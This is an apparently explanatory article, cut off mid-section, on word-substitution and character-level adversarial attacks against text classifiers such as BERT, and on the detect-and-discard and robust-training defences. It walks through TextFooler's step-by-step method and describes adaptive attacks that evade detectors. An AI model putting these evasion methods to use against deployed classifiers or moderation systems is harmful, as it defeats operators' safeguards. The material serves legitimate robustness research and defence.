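# Detecting or withstanding adversarial text: the detect-and-discard strategy and its combination with robust training

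## How text models are attacked, and the two ways to respond

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err without changing what the input means to a human reader. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too faint for people to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. In text, an attacker has to swap, add or remove whole characters or words, so a reader can in principle spot every change, but the attacks still work. They usually target classifiers, which are models that sort texts into a few categories, such as positive or negative reviews, news topics, or toxic or harmless comments. The model under attack is called the victim model.

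The operator of a text model can respond to attacks in two ways. They can add a detector, which scores each input for signs of attack, and discard inputs that score too high. Or they can train the model to label altered text correctly. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from word-substitution attacks, which search for near-synonyms that change the model's prediction.

### One movie review, step by step

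*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that later work often uses. One of the paper's examples starts from a hostile movie review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word. The attacker cannot look inside the model, but can send it any text and get back a label with a confidence score.

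TextFooler first works out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label drops:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the score for the correct label $Y$ on the full text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If the score for "negative" were 0.95 with "contrived" and 0.60 without it, the importance of "contrived" would be 0.35. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. The attack then sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

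Next, TextFooler takes the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements from a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers (a vector) so that related words lie close together. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The embedding is "counter-fitted", meaning that its makers moved synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. TextFooler discards candidates whose part of speech differs from the original word's. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates that change the sentence's vector too much.

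TextFooler then runs the remaining candidates through the victim model. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words. On this review it succeeded with three swaps, which turned the situations into "engineered circumstances" and left the characters "fully" estranged from reality.

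On 1,000 movie reviews averaging 20 words each, the attack cut the LSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%. It changed about 15% of the words and needed 126 queries per review on average. The accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model that users adapt to tasks like this one, fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The ranking step accounts for much of the drop. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right.

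The 11.5% is BERT's accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which counts only attempts on inputs the model originally labeled correctly. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so it kept 13.4% of its original accuracy and the attack success rate was 86.6%.

### The formal definition

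Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the conditions for a successful adversarial example $x_{adv}$ of an input $x$ like this:

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{adv}), \qquad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, c$$

$F$ is the victim model, and $F^*$ is an imaginary oracle that always gives the true label. Each $C_i$ is a constraint that equals 1 when the two texts count as indistinguishable in some respect. So the model labels the original text correctly, its prediction changes on the altered text, and the two texts satisfy every similarity constraint.

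*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints into four groups: meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone sneaking a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, while someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't much care whether readers notice the alterations, because they know the copy is pirated.

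The formula applies the oracle only to the original text, so it doesn't require the altered text to keep the same true label. The attacker assumes the label stays the same as long as the constraints hold. This is usually reasonable, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. More often, the assumption fails because the constraints are too loose, and the model may then be counted as wrong even though the meaning of the text has changed.

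### The attacks in common use

Word-substitution attacks differ mainly in where they get their replacement words and how strictly they check them. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) list the settings of four of these attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency, 2019) takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and applies no further similarity check. TextFooler uses the embedding described above. Hauser and colleagues ran it with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, but the original paper by Jin and colleagues gives 0.7, so two results "against TextFooler" may not be for the same attack. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from context, to suggest 48 replacements that would fit. Its sentence-similarity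 threshold is very lax (0.2), though it may replace at most 40% of the words. BAE (2020) also uses BERT's suggestions but requires a sentence similarity of 0.936. TextFooler-adjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, uses the same search but raises the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and adds a grammar checker.

Character-level attacks misspell words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes several. DeepWordBug finds the important words and then inserts, deletes or swaps letters in them. HotFlip chooses its letter changes using the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each part of the input. TextBugger mixes misspellings with word substitutions. A cruder method, adding full stops and spaces inside words, lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective,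 Google's comment-rating service. A spell-checker catches many of these misspellings, but it can't catch a correctly spelled synonym.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The researchers who devised these attacks thought the altered texts kept their meaning and read naturally. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 altered movie reviews. The judges gave the altered and original texts the same sentiment label 92% of the time, scored their similarity at 0.91 out of 1, and rated the grammar of the altered texts at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Li and colleagues likewise describe BERT-Attack's output as fluent and faithful in meaning.

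Morris and colleagues found problems with both meaning and grammar in the text TextFooler produces. In one example, a film description changes from "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model that labels the second version negative is not clearly wrong. When people were asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, where 4 means "agree". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's outputs.

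TextFooler-adjusted is a version of the attack with constraints tightened until human judges roughly agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. With these constraints, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short movie reviews, from 85.0% to 13.9% on long ones, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp restaurant reviews. Removing only the word-similarity constraint brought the success rate back to between 53% and 87% on those datasets, which shows that most of the attack's power came from replacements that were not close synonyms.

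Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers individual word swaps, with a few words of context, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the meaning was preserved. They counted a swap as valid if its average score was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid.

| Attack on BERT | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Swaps rated above 5, in context | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
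|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 3% | about 1% |

AG News is a collection of news items in four topics. The last column is an estimate. If a share $p$ of swaps is valid, an attack with $i$ swaps passes with probability $p^i$, and Hauser and colleagues average this over the number of words that each attack changes. At 24% per swap, a two-word attack passes about 6% of the time and a three-word attack about 1%. This treats swaps as independent, which they aren't, but Hauser and colleagues argue that the error makes the attacks look better than they are. The all-or-nothing rule makes them look worse, because a single clumsy synonym disqualifies a review whose sentiment is still clear.

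The bad swaps come from the sources that attacks use to find replacement words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS and found that only 20.2% matched the sense in which the original text used the word. Another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to the sense of recommending that somebody do something. The embedding was no better, since on average only about one of a word's 30 nearest neighbours was a WordNet synonym in any sense. WordNet is a strict standard, and human readers would accept some of the words it leaves out, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

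Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both attribute the inventors' much more favorable ratings to the question raters were asked. People will call two long passages "similar" if they differ in a few words, but they are more critical when asked about the changed words. Some points do favor the attackers. Jin and colleagues' 92% concerns the label, which is what the model has to get right in sentiment classification. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), even human-made substitutions added grammatical errors to 34.7% of texts, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler and 22.4% for SememePSO, another automatic attack. Human raters in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) put TextFooler ahead of the other methods in that comparison on most criteria, although readability generally fell as the attacks got stronger.

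On balance, the critics have the better case against the headline success rates, but they have not shown that the threat is imaginary. TextFooler-adjusted still fools BERT on 5% to 15% of inputs, and Hauser and colleagues think its thresholds are too strict because they also exclude word swaps that people accept. The critics' point matters when comparing responses, because a high score against plain TextFooler partly measures how well a system copes with odd English.

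### Detection and defence

Yoo and colleagues take their division of the responses from work on images. Detection aims to tell an adversarial input from a normal one, while defence aims to predict the correct output for the adversarial input. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, citing a 2020 computer-vision paper by Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes. Their account of detection also includes discarding the detected inputs. Yoo and colleagues call this "discard-rather-than-correct", and it means that the flagged review gets no label.

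Defence in this narrow sense relies mostly on robust training, which aims to make models predict correctly on adversarial examples, often by including such examples in the training data. The two responses can be combined, and Zheng and colleagues suggest integrating detection with existing defences.

Some researchers use "defence" more broadly, to include detection. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) divides "defensive methods" into adversarial training and adversarial detection, and its detection category includes systems that repair the input rather than reject it. Goyal and colleagues also count mechanisms that detect adversarial inputs among the defences. A claim that a "defence" stops 90% of attacks can therefore mean that the model answers correctly or that it doesn't answer, and readers can tell which only from the description of the experiment.

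### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in their access to the victim model. In the white-box setting, they have its parameters and can use the gradients to find which words matter. In the black-box setting, they can only send queries. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs confidence scores. An attacker who sees only the label can't measure how much the score falls when a word is removed, and has to search with less information. Attackers can also prepare their texts on a different model and hope that they also fool the victim. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this worked poorly for long movie reviews, where the LSTM was still 85.1% accurate on texts that had fooled BERT. It worked better for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), where two other models scored only 54.6% and 58.2% on texts built against BERT.

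When a detector protects the model, attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. A static attack targets only the victim model, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the whole system, including the detector. Yoo and colleagues further distinguish an adversary who knows the detection method but lacks the model's parameters from one who has full access. Knowledge of the detector matters because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, ordinary attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the texts they produce tend to sit just across the model's decision boundary. A detector can use this closeness to identify them, but an informed attacker can remove the clue by pushing the text further past the boundary. Earlier detectors did badly on such "far-boundary" texts, which motivated the detector in *ADDMU* (2022).

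### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Yoo and colleagues fix the FPR at 10% throughout. Their text describes TPR as the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, which is precision, but the other scores in their results are consistent only if the figures are TPRs as defined here.

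AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. AUC does not depend on prevalence, the share of incoming inputs that are adversarial, but the proportion of flagged texts that are false alarms depends heavily on it. Zheng and colleagues test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, a prevalence of 50%, which few real systems would face.

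Residual error measures the detector and the model together, as the share of attacks that both fool the model and pass the detector. Suppose an attacker alters 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and changes the model's label on 80 of them, and the detector flags 60 of those 80. The true positive rate (TPR) on successful attacks is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the residual error is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Yoo and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues include only successful attacks in their main tests.

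## Choosing between rejecting an attacked text and labelling it correctly

Whether to reject an attacked text or label it correctly depends on what the labels are for and who bears the consequences when a text is left unlabelled.

### The argument for discarding

Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding attacked texts with the example of a firm that runs a sentiment classifier on reviews to find out what its customers think. The firm isn't trying to learn the opinion of someone who sends altered reviews, so that person's text can skew the results even when the classifier labels it correctly.

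Suppose the firm has 1,000 honest reviews, of which 700 are positive. An attacker adds 100 reviews that any human would call negative but that the model labels positive. The firm now counts 800 positive reviews out of 1,100, or 72.7%, when the true figure is 70%. A perfectly robust model would label the added reviews negative, and the firm would count 700 out of 1,100, or 63.6%, which is further from the true figure. Discarding the 100 reviews brings the figure back to 70%.

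Yoo and colleagues point out that adversarial training usually makes a model worse on normal text. They add that an operator with a good detector could send flagged texts to a separate mechanism instead of discarding them.

The survey argument is right, but it covers a narrow threat. Somebody who wants to skew a tally can post 100 ordinary fake reviews, which a detector of adversarial text would not be expected to flag. Altering the wording helps the attacker only when people and the model both see the text, for instance when shoppers read a scathing review that the site counts as praise in its average score.

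The argument also makes detection harder, because a review that should be discarded for who wrote it should be discarded even when the attack fails and the model labels it correctly. Yoo and colleagues accept this in their appendix. The stricter attacks usually fail. TextFooler-adjusted fooled BERT on 11% of long movie reviews and 5% of news items. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts to the test set, their detector did about as well as before on TextFooler and PWWS, which rarely fail on the long reviews, but its AUC dropped drastically on BAE and TextFooler-adjusted. Some failed attempts were nearly identical to clean text, and it is hard to see how any detector could pick those out. The usual test includes only successful attacks, so it is a poor guide for the survey firm, even though that firm is the main example in favour of detection.

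The detector may also discard honest reviews by mistake. If it does so at the same rate for positive and negative reviews, the firm only loses a little sample size, but unequal rates introduce a new bias. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, perhaps because angry customers use more unusual words. The firm then keeps 665 positive and 240 negative reviews and measures 73.5% positive, which is worse than the 72.7% it got from the undefended model. A firm that plans to discard flagged reviews should check the false positive rate separately for each label before trusting the result.

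### When a discard does harm

A moderation system that flags a post as an attack instead of labelling it still has to decide whether to leave the post up. If flagged posts stay up, an attacker can succeed by triggering the detector, without having to fool the model. Removing them means that honest users lose posts flagged by mistake. At the 10% false positive rate that Yoo and colleagues use, the system would remove one honest post in ten, and where attacks are rare, most of the removed posts would be honest.

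The remaining option is to send flagged posts to a human moderator. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes this kind of deferral as a way to save time, since people review only a small number of hard cases. An attacker can make that number large by sending many posts that trigger the detector. A model that labels the altered post correctly avoids the need for review, so the platform can act at once.

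Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint about image research in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. Most studies of classifiers with a reject option do not penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered input. Their example is a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, so a human has to step in.

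Assuming that rejections are free can hide most of a method's errors. CCAT, an earlier method, rejects only 1.82% of clean images of handwritten digits. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4, it scores 75.5% on altered images if every rejection counts as a success. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of 0.02 or less is enough to make CCAT reject. When Chen and colleagues counted rejections of changes that small as errors, CCAT's error rate rose from 24.5% to 99.4%. Their own method's rate rose only from 9.6% to 9.7%, so a method with a reject option doesn't have to reject slightly altered images this often.

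They propose that the penalty for rejecting an input should be highest when the input is unaltered, and should fall, or at least not rise, as the alteration gets bigger. This works well for text. A review with one word swapped for a near-synonym looks like something an honest customer might have typed, so the penalty for rejecting it should be almost as high as for a clean review. Rejecting a review with fifteen odd substitutions should carry a smaller penalty.

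### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to decline an answer goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. A model should answer only while the expected cost of an error is below the cost of rejecting. If $p$ is the probability that the model's best label is correct, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong label and $C_r$ the cost of a rejection, then the model should answer when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

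Suppose a wrong decision on a post costs a platform \$5 and a human check costs \$1. The ratio is 0.2, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. At 70%, the expected cost of an error is \$1.50, so the post should go to a moderator. At 88%, the expected cost is \$0.60, so the model should decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio and points out that the model doesn't need to estimate this probability accurately, only to determine whether it is above the threshold, here 80%.

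If the moderators are overloaded and a check costs \$3, the model should never reject a text. With two labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so answering costs at most \$2.50 on average.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose leaving up a toxic post costs \$20, removing a harmless one costs \$5, and a check still costs \$1. The platform should then remove the post if the probability of toxicity is above 80%, leave it up if it is below 5%, and send everything in between to a person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies from input to input, which suits an operator who runs one model for several purposes. Discarding a review does almost no harm to a survey, while discarding a message to a crisis line might do as much harm as labelling it wrongly.

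Chow's rule doesn't quite fit the survey argument, because the firm wants to drop attackers' texts even when they are labelled correctly. Similar reasoning gives a second rule. Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker wrote the text, $a$ the harm from counting an attacker's text, and $h$ the harm from losing an honest one. Discarding the text does less expected harm than keeping it when $qa > (1-q)h$, or $q > h/(a+h)$. If counting an attacker's text is three times as bad as losing an honest one, the firm should discard any text with more than a 25% chance of coming from an attacker.

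The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the model's probabilities. Chow's rule is optimal only if they are exact, which is impossible in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rejector through the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which cannot be observed. The gap may be tolerable on ordinary text, but an attacker chooses words to widen it. An 80% threshold would catch many texts from ordinary attacks, which sit close to the decision boundary. It would miss texts from an attacker who keeps changing words until the model is confident in the wrong label. In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues let the attack run until that confidence exceeded 90%.

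Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where the model can't tell the classes apart, from rejection for novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. They place adversarial examples under novelty. Chow's rule was made for ambiguity, so an operator who wants to catch attacks needs a detector that uses more than the model's confidence.

### Is rejecting the easier problem?

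Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an altered text is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems. Rejection seems easier because a system only has to notice that something is wrong, whereas to label the text correctly it has to undo the damage.

The proof needs a way to measure how far apart two inputs are. For images this might be the largest change to any pixel, and for text the number of swapped words. Let $f$ be a classifier with a reject option, so for each input it either gives a label or rejects. Call $f$ robust on an input $x$ at distance $d$ if two things hold:

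- $f$ gives $x$ itself the correct label $y$.
- For every altered version within distance $d$ of $x$, $f$ either gives the label $y$ or rejects.

The first condition matters because otherwise a system could pass by rejecting everything.

Tramèr uses $f$ to build a new classifier $g$ that always answers. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which may or may not have been tampered with, $g$ works like this:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ gives a label, output that label.
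2. If $f$ rejects, search all inputs within distance $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and output the label $f$ gives to it.
3. If the search finds nothing, guess at random.

The claim is that wherever $f$ is robust at distance $d$, $g$ is robust at distance $d/2$. Suppose $f$ is robust at distance $d$ on $x$, and an attacker changes $x$ into some $\hat{x}$ within $d/2$ of $x$.

If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $d$ of $x$.

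If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, then $g$ starts searching. The search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ is itself within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and $f$ accepts $x$. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

$$\text{dist}(x, x') \le \text{dist}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{dist}(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2} = d.$$

So $x'$ is within $d$ of the original, $f$ has accepted it, and its label must be $y$. In both cases $g$ outputs the correct label, so it fails on no more inputs at distance $d/2$ than $f$ does at distance $d$. On clean inputs, $g$ is also at least as accurate as $f$.

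Step 2 needs only one accepted neighbour, not a vote, because $f$'s robustness guarantees that every accepted input in the area has the right label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

### What this means for claims about detectors

Nobody can run $g$ on images, because step 2 has to search a continuous region for a point that a neural network accepts, and there is no efficient exact method for that. So the theorem doesn't turn a detector into a usable classifier, and detection could still be easier when computing time is limited.

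Tramèr uses this result as a sanity check. The classifier $g$ needs no more training data than $f$, only more computation per input, and in his view nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness. The limit seemed to be a lack of data, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, already gets 100% of the *training* images right under attack but does poorly on new ones. If that is correct, a claim about a detector at distance $d$ should be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at $d/2$.

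Tramèr applied the check to 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One CIFAR-10 detector's results amounted to 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9, counting rejections as successes. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr leans towards the view that the detectors were weaker than they looked, rather than that they implied a huge, unnoticed breakthrough in classification. His main reasons are that most of the 14 papers had tested against fixed attacks, and that other researchers had already broken several such detectors, including some of the ten covered by Carlini and Wagner in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

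The factor of two holds almost exactly for defences whose robustness is mathematically proven. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at a given distance, and a separately developed detector has 37% at twice that distance.

Tramèr checks published detector figures by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the model's ordinary error rate, then subtracting the total from 100%. An AUC alone isn't enough for this calculation. Yoo and colleagues report that their detector catches 96.6% of successful TextFooler attacks on long movie reviews at a 10% false positive rate, protecting a BERT model with an error rate of 8.1%. The result is $100 - 10 - 3.4 - 8.1 = 78.5\%$. If this figure held against every attack of TextFooler's size, there would be a slow classifier with at least 78.5% accuracy against attacks half that size, which can be compared with the accuracy of robustly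 trained models. Yoo and colleagues don't claim this, though. The attack they tested was static, and a worst-case attacker could do better.

Newer results weaken part of Tramèr's reasoning. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) cite experiments in which reasoning models became more robust, with some exceptions, when they spent more computation on each query. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for an artificial task of generating answers, computation after the input arrives can provide robustness that no fixed model can match. If computation can sometimes replace data, a strong detector is somewhat less suspicious than Tramèr's argument suggests, though the theorem itself is unaffected.

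### The same proof for a 40-word text

In text, the search region is finite, and for short texts it can be small enough to check. Take a text of 40 words where each word has 10 permitted alternatives, and suppose that a classifier with a reject option is robust to 4 substitutions. The theorem gives a classifier that always answers and is robust to 2. When $f$ rejects a text, $g$ looks through every variant with at most two words changed:

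$$1 + 40 \times 10 + \binom{40}{2} \times 10^2 = 1 + 400 + 78{,}000 = 78{,}401.$$

That is the worst case, because $g$ can stop at the first variant that $f$ accepts. At an assumed 1,000 texts per second, it would take about 78 seconds, which is too slow for a comment section but acceptable for a small number of important documents.

The number of variants grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of swaps. A 160-word review, about the median length in the IMDB set of movie reviews, has 1,273,601 variants within two swaps. To withstand four swaps on the 40-word text, $g$ (built from a detector robust to eight) might have to check about 924 million variants. TextFooler changed about 15% of the words in the short reviews described earlier. At that rate it would change six words out of 40, which gives about 3.9 trillion variants. The "inefficient classifier" is therefore a practical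 option against very small attacks, but only a theoretical one against attacks of the usual size.

The calculation also assumes something false about synonyms. The proof uses the fact that the attacker's changes and the search's changes are of the same kind and add up. For word swaps, this takes two properties:

- **Symmetry.** If the attacker can replace "film" with "movie", the search must be able to replace "movie" with "film". Otherwise it may never get back to the original text, and it could come up empty.
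- **Transitivity.** If "film" can become "movie" and "movie" can become "picture", then "picture" must be on the list for "film". Otherwise the search may find a text that the attacker could never have made from the original, and the robustness of $f$ says nothing about texts like that.

With both properties, the vocabulary falls into separate groups in which every word is a permitted swap for every other. Real synonym lists don't form such groups. "Recommend" can be swapped for "urge" and "urge" for "press", but few people would swap "recommend" for "press". Lists of nearest neighbours in an embedding aren't symmetric either. A word in a crowded part of the space can be among the 50 nearest neighbours of a remote word without the remote word being among its own 50. Tramèr notes the same limit for images, where the usual way of measuring a sticker-like patch violates the triangle inequality,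 so the proof no longer holds.

An operator could group the words by merging any lists that overlap, but the groups would soon contain words with quite different meanings. The detector would then have to be robust to swaps among all the words in a group.

When the synonyms come from an embedding, measuring distance by angle is a better repair, because the angle between word vectors obeys the triangle inequality and cosine similarity doesn't. One TextFooler setting requires a similarity of at least 0.5, which allows words up to 60 degrees apart. The proof halves both the number of swaps and the angle allowed for each, so if $f$ is robust to 4 swaps of up to 60 degrees, it gives a $g$ that is robust to 2 swaps of up to 30 degrees. Thirty degrees corresponds to a similarity of 0.87, close to the 0.9 that TextFooler-adjusted requires. The repair also requires dropping the 50-word cap and the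 sentence-similarity check, so $f$ must withstand a broader attack than TextFooler makes.

### From a robust model to a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse, which may be more useful for text: a classifier that is robust at distance $d/2$ can be turned into one that is robust with rejection at distance $d$. The new classifier checks everything within $d/2$ of each input and rejects the input if any neighbour gets a different label. If an attacker finds a text at distance $d$ from the original that the first classifier mislabels, a point halfway between the two texts is within $d/2$ of both. That point gets the correct label, which differs from the attacked text's label, so the new classifier rejects the attacked text.

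The system loses clean accuracy because it now rejects any unattacked text with a differently labelled neighbour. On clean inputs, it may do no better than the original classifier does under attack.

An operator can soften this by checking a smaller neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues prove the general trade-off for images and build a method on it that searches the neighbourhood with gradients instead of checking every point. For word swaps it comes down to simple arithmetic. If a model labels a text correctly after any $r$ swaps, and the system rejects whenever a variant within $k$ swaps gets a different label (with $k$ no larger than $r$), then it labels the text correctly after up to $r-k$ swaps and either labels it correctly or rejects it after up to $r+k$. For the 40-word text and a model robust to 2 swaps, with tidy synonym groups again, the options are:

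| Neighbourhood checked | Correct label guaranteed up to | Correct label or rejection guaranteed up to | Model runs per text, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 swaps | 2 swaps | 1 |
| 1 swap | 1 swap | 3 swaps | 401 |
| 2 swaps | 0 swaps (clean text only) | 4 swaps | 78,401 |

The survey firm would probably prefer the bottom row if it had enough computing power, since losing a review does it little harm. The moderation platform has more reason to stay near the top. The middle row looks like a decent compromise for many uses, because unattacked texts that differ by a word still get their label and 401 runs of a small classifier is a manageable amount of computation. But every row starts from a model that is already robust to two swaps, and a detector can't provide that robustness.

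The table applies to lightly altered texts with one correct label each. It doesn't cover posts that an attacker writes from scratch, because they have no honest original from which to count swaps. Gluch and colleagues point out that Tramèr's reduction doesn't cover arbitrary inputs and attackers with limited computing power. They also explain why disagreement between runs stops being a useful signal when a model generates text. If two runs of a classifier give different labels, at least one is wrong, but two different answers from a chatbot may both be fine.

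## Training the model to withstand altered text

The guarantees in the last table all depend on a model that already labels lightly altered texts correctly. Developers try to get such a model through robust training. The simplest form, called adversarial data augmentation, adds attacked texts to the training data. A developer trains a classifier as usual, then runs an attack such as TextFooler on some of the training texts, chosen either at random or by using a detector's scores to find the most useful ones. The developer gives each altered text that fools the model the label of its original, then trains again on the old and new texts together. The objective is still a low average loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability), but over a larger set of texts.

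The altered texts added to the training data cover very little of what an attacker could do. A 40-word text with 10 alternatives per word has about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$ variants, and each attack adds only one of them to the training data. MixADA, which refined the method in 2020, also trains on blends of pairs of examples to cover more of the space. With either method, the developer has to know which attack to prepare for.

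Attacking the training data also takes a lot of computation. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) counted 488 queries per movie review when TextFooler attacked an ordinary BERT model. Training on one review takes about as much computation as three queries, so attacking every training review once takes about as much as 160 training passes through the data.

A fixed set of attacked texts also becomes outdated, because an attacker can look for new weaknesses in the retrained model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, therefore repeated the attack in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model on 200 training texts and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss. They raised the attack's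 strength from 8 to 64 search steps during training, because an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeded in later rounds.

### Searching among word vectors

A cheaper approach alters the vectors that represent the words instead of the words themselves. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst small change $\delta$ to the embeddings:

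$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The inner maximum stands for the attacker and the outer minimum for the training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner part as follows:

1. Start with a very small $\delta$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
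3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ in that direction. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the model's parameters to lower the loss at $X+\delta$.

FreeLB (2020) runs the same search but also collects the gradient for the model's parameters at every step, since each step already needs a forward and backward pass through the model. It then uses all of these gradients in the update.

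The altered vectors usually don't belong to any real word, so an attacker couldn't produce them by typing. The hope is that a model whose output is stable around each word will also be stable when an attacker swaps in a neighbouring word. Li and colleagues found that the usual limit of $\epsilon = 0.01$ was too small for this. Removing it raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler on news items from 21.8% to 45.2%. Without the limit, the number of steps controls how far the search can go, since $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can't move $\delta$ much further than $t\alpha$.

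Their own version, FreeLB++, drops the limit and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and then fell, perhaps because the altered vectors no longer resembled the original text. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so FreeLB++ multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly 10 on IMDB and 30 on AG News.

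### Training over a word's synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE, 2020) and ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination, 2021) use synonyms to decide where to search. They replace the vector of word $i$ with a weighted average of the vectors of that word and its synonyms, $s_{i1}, s_{i2}, \dots$:

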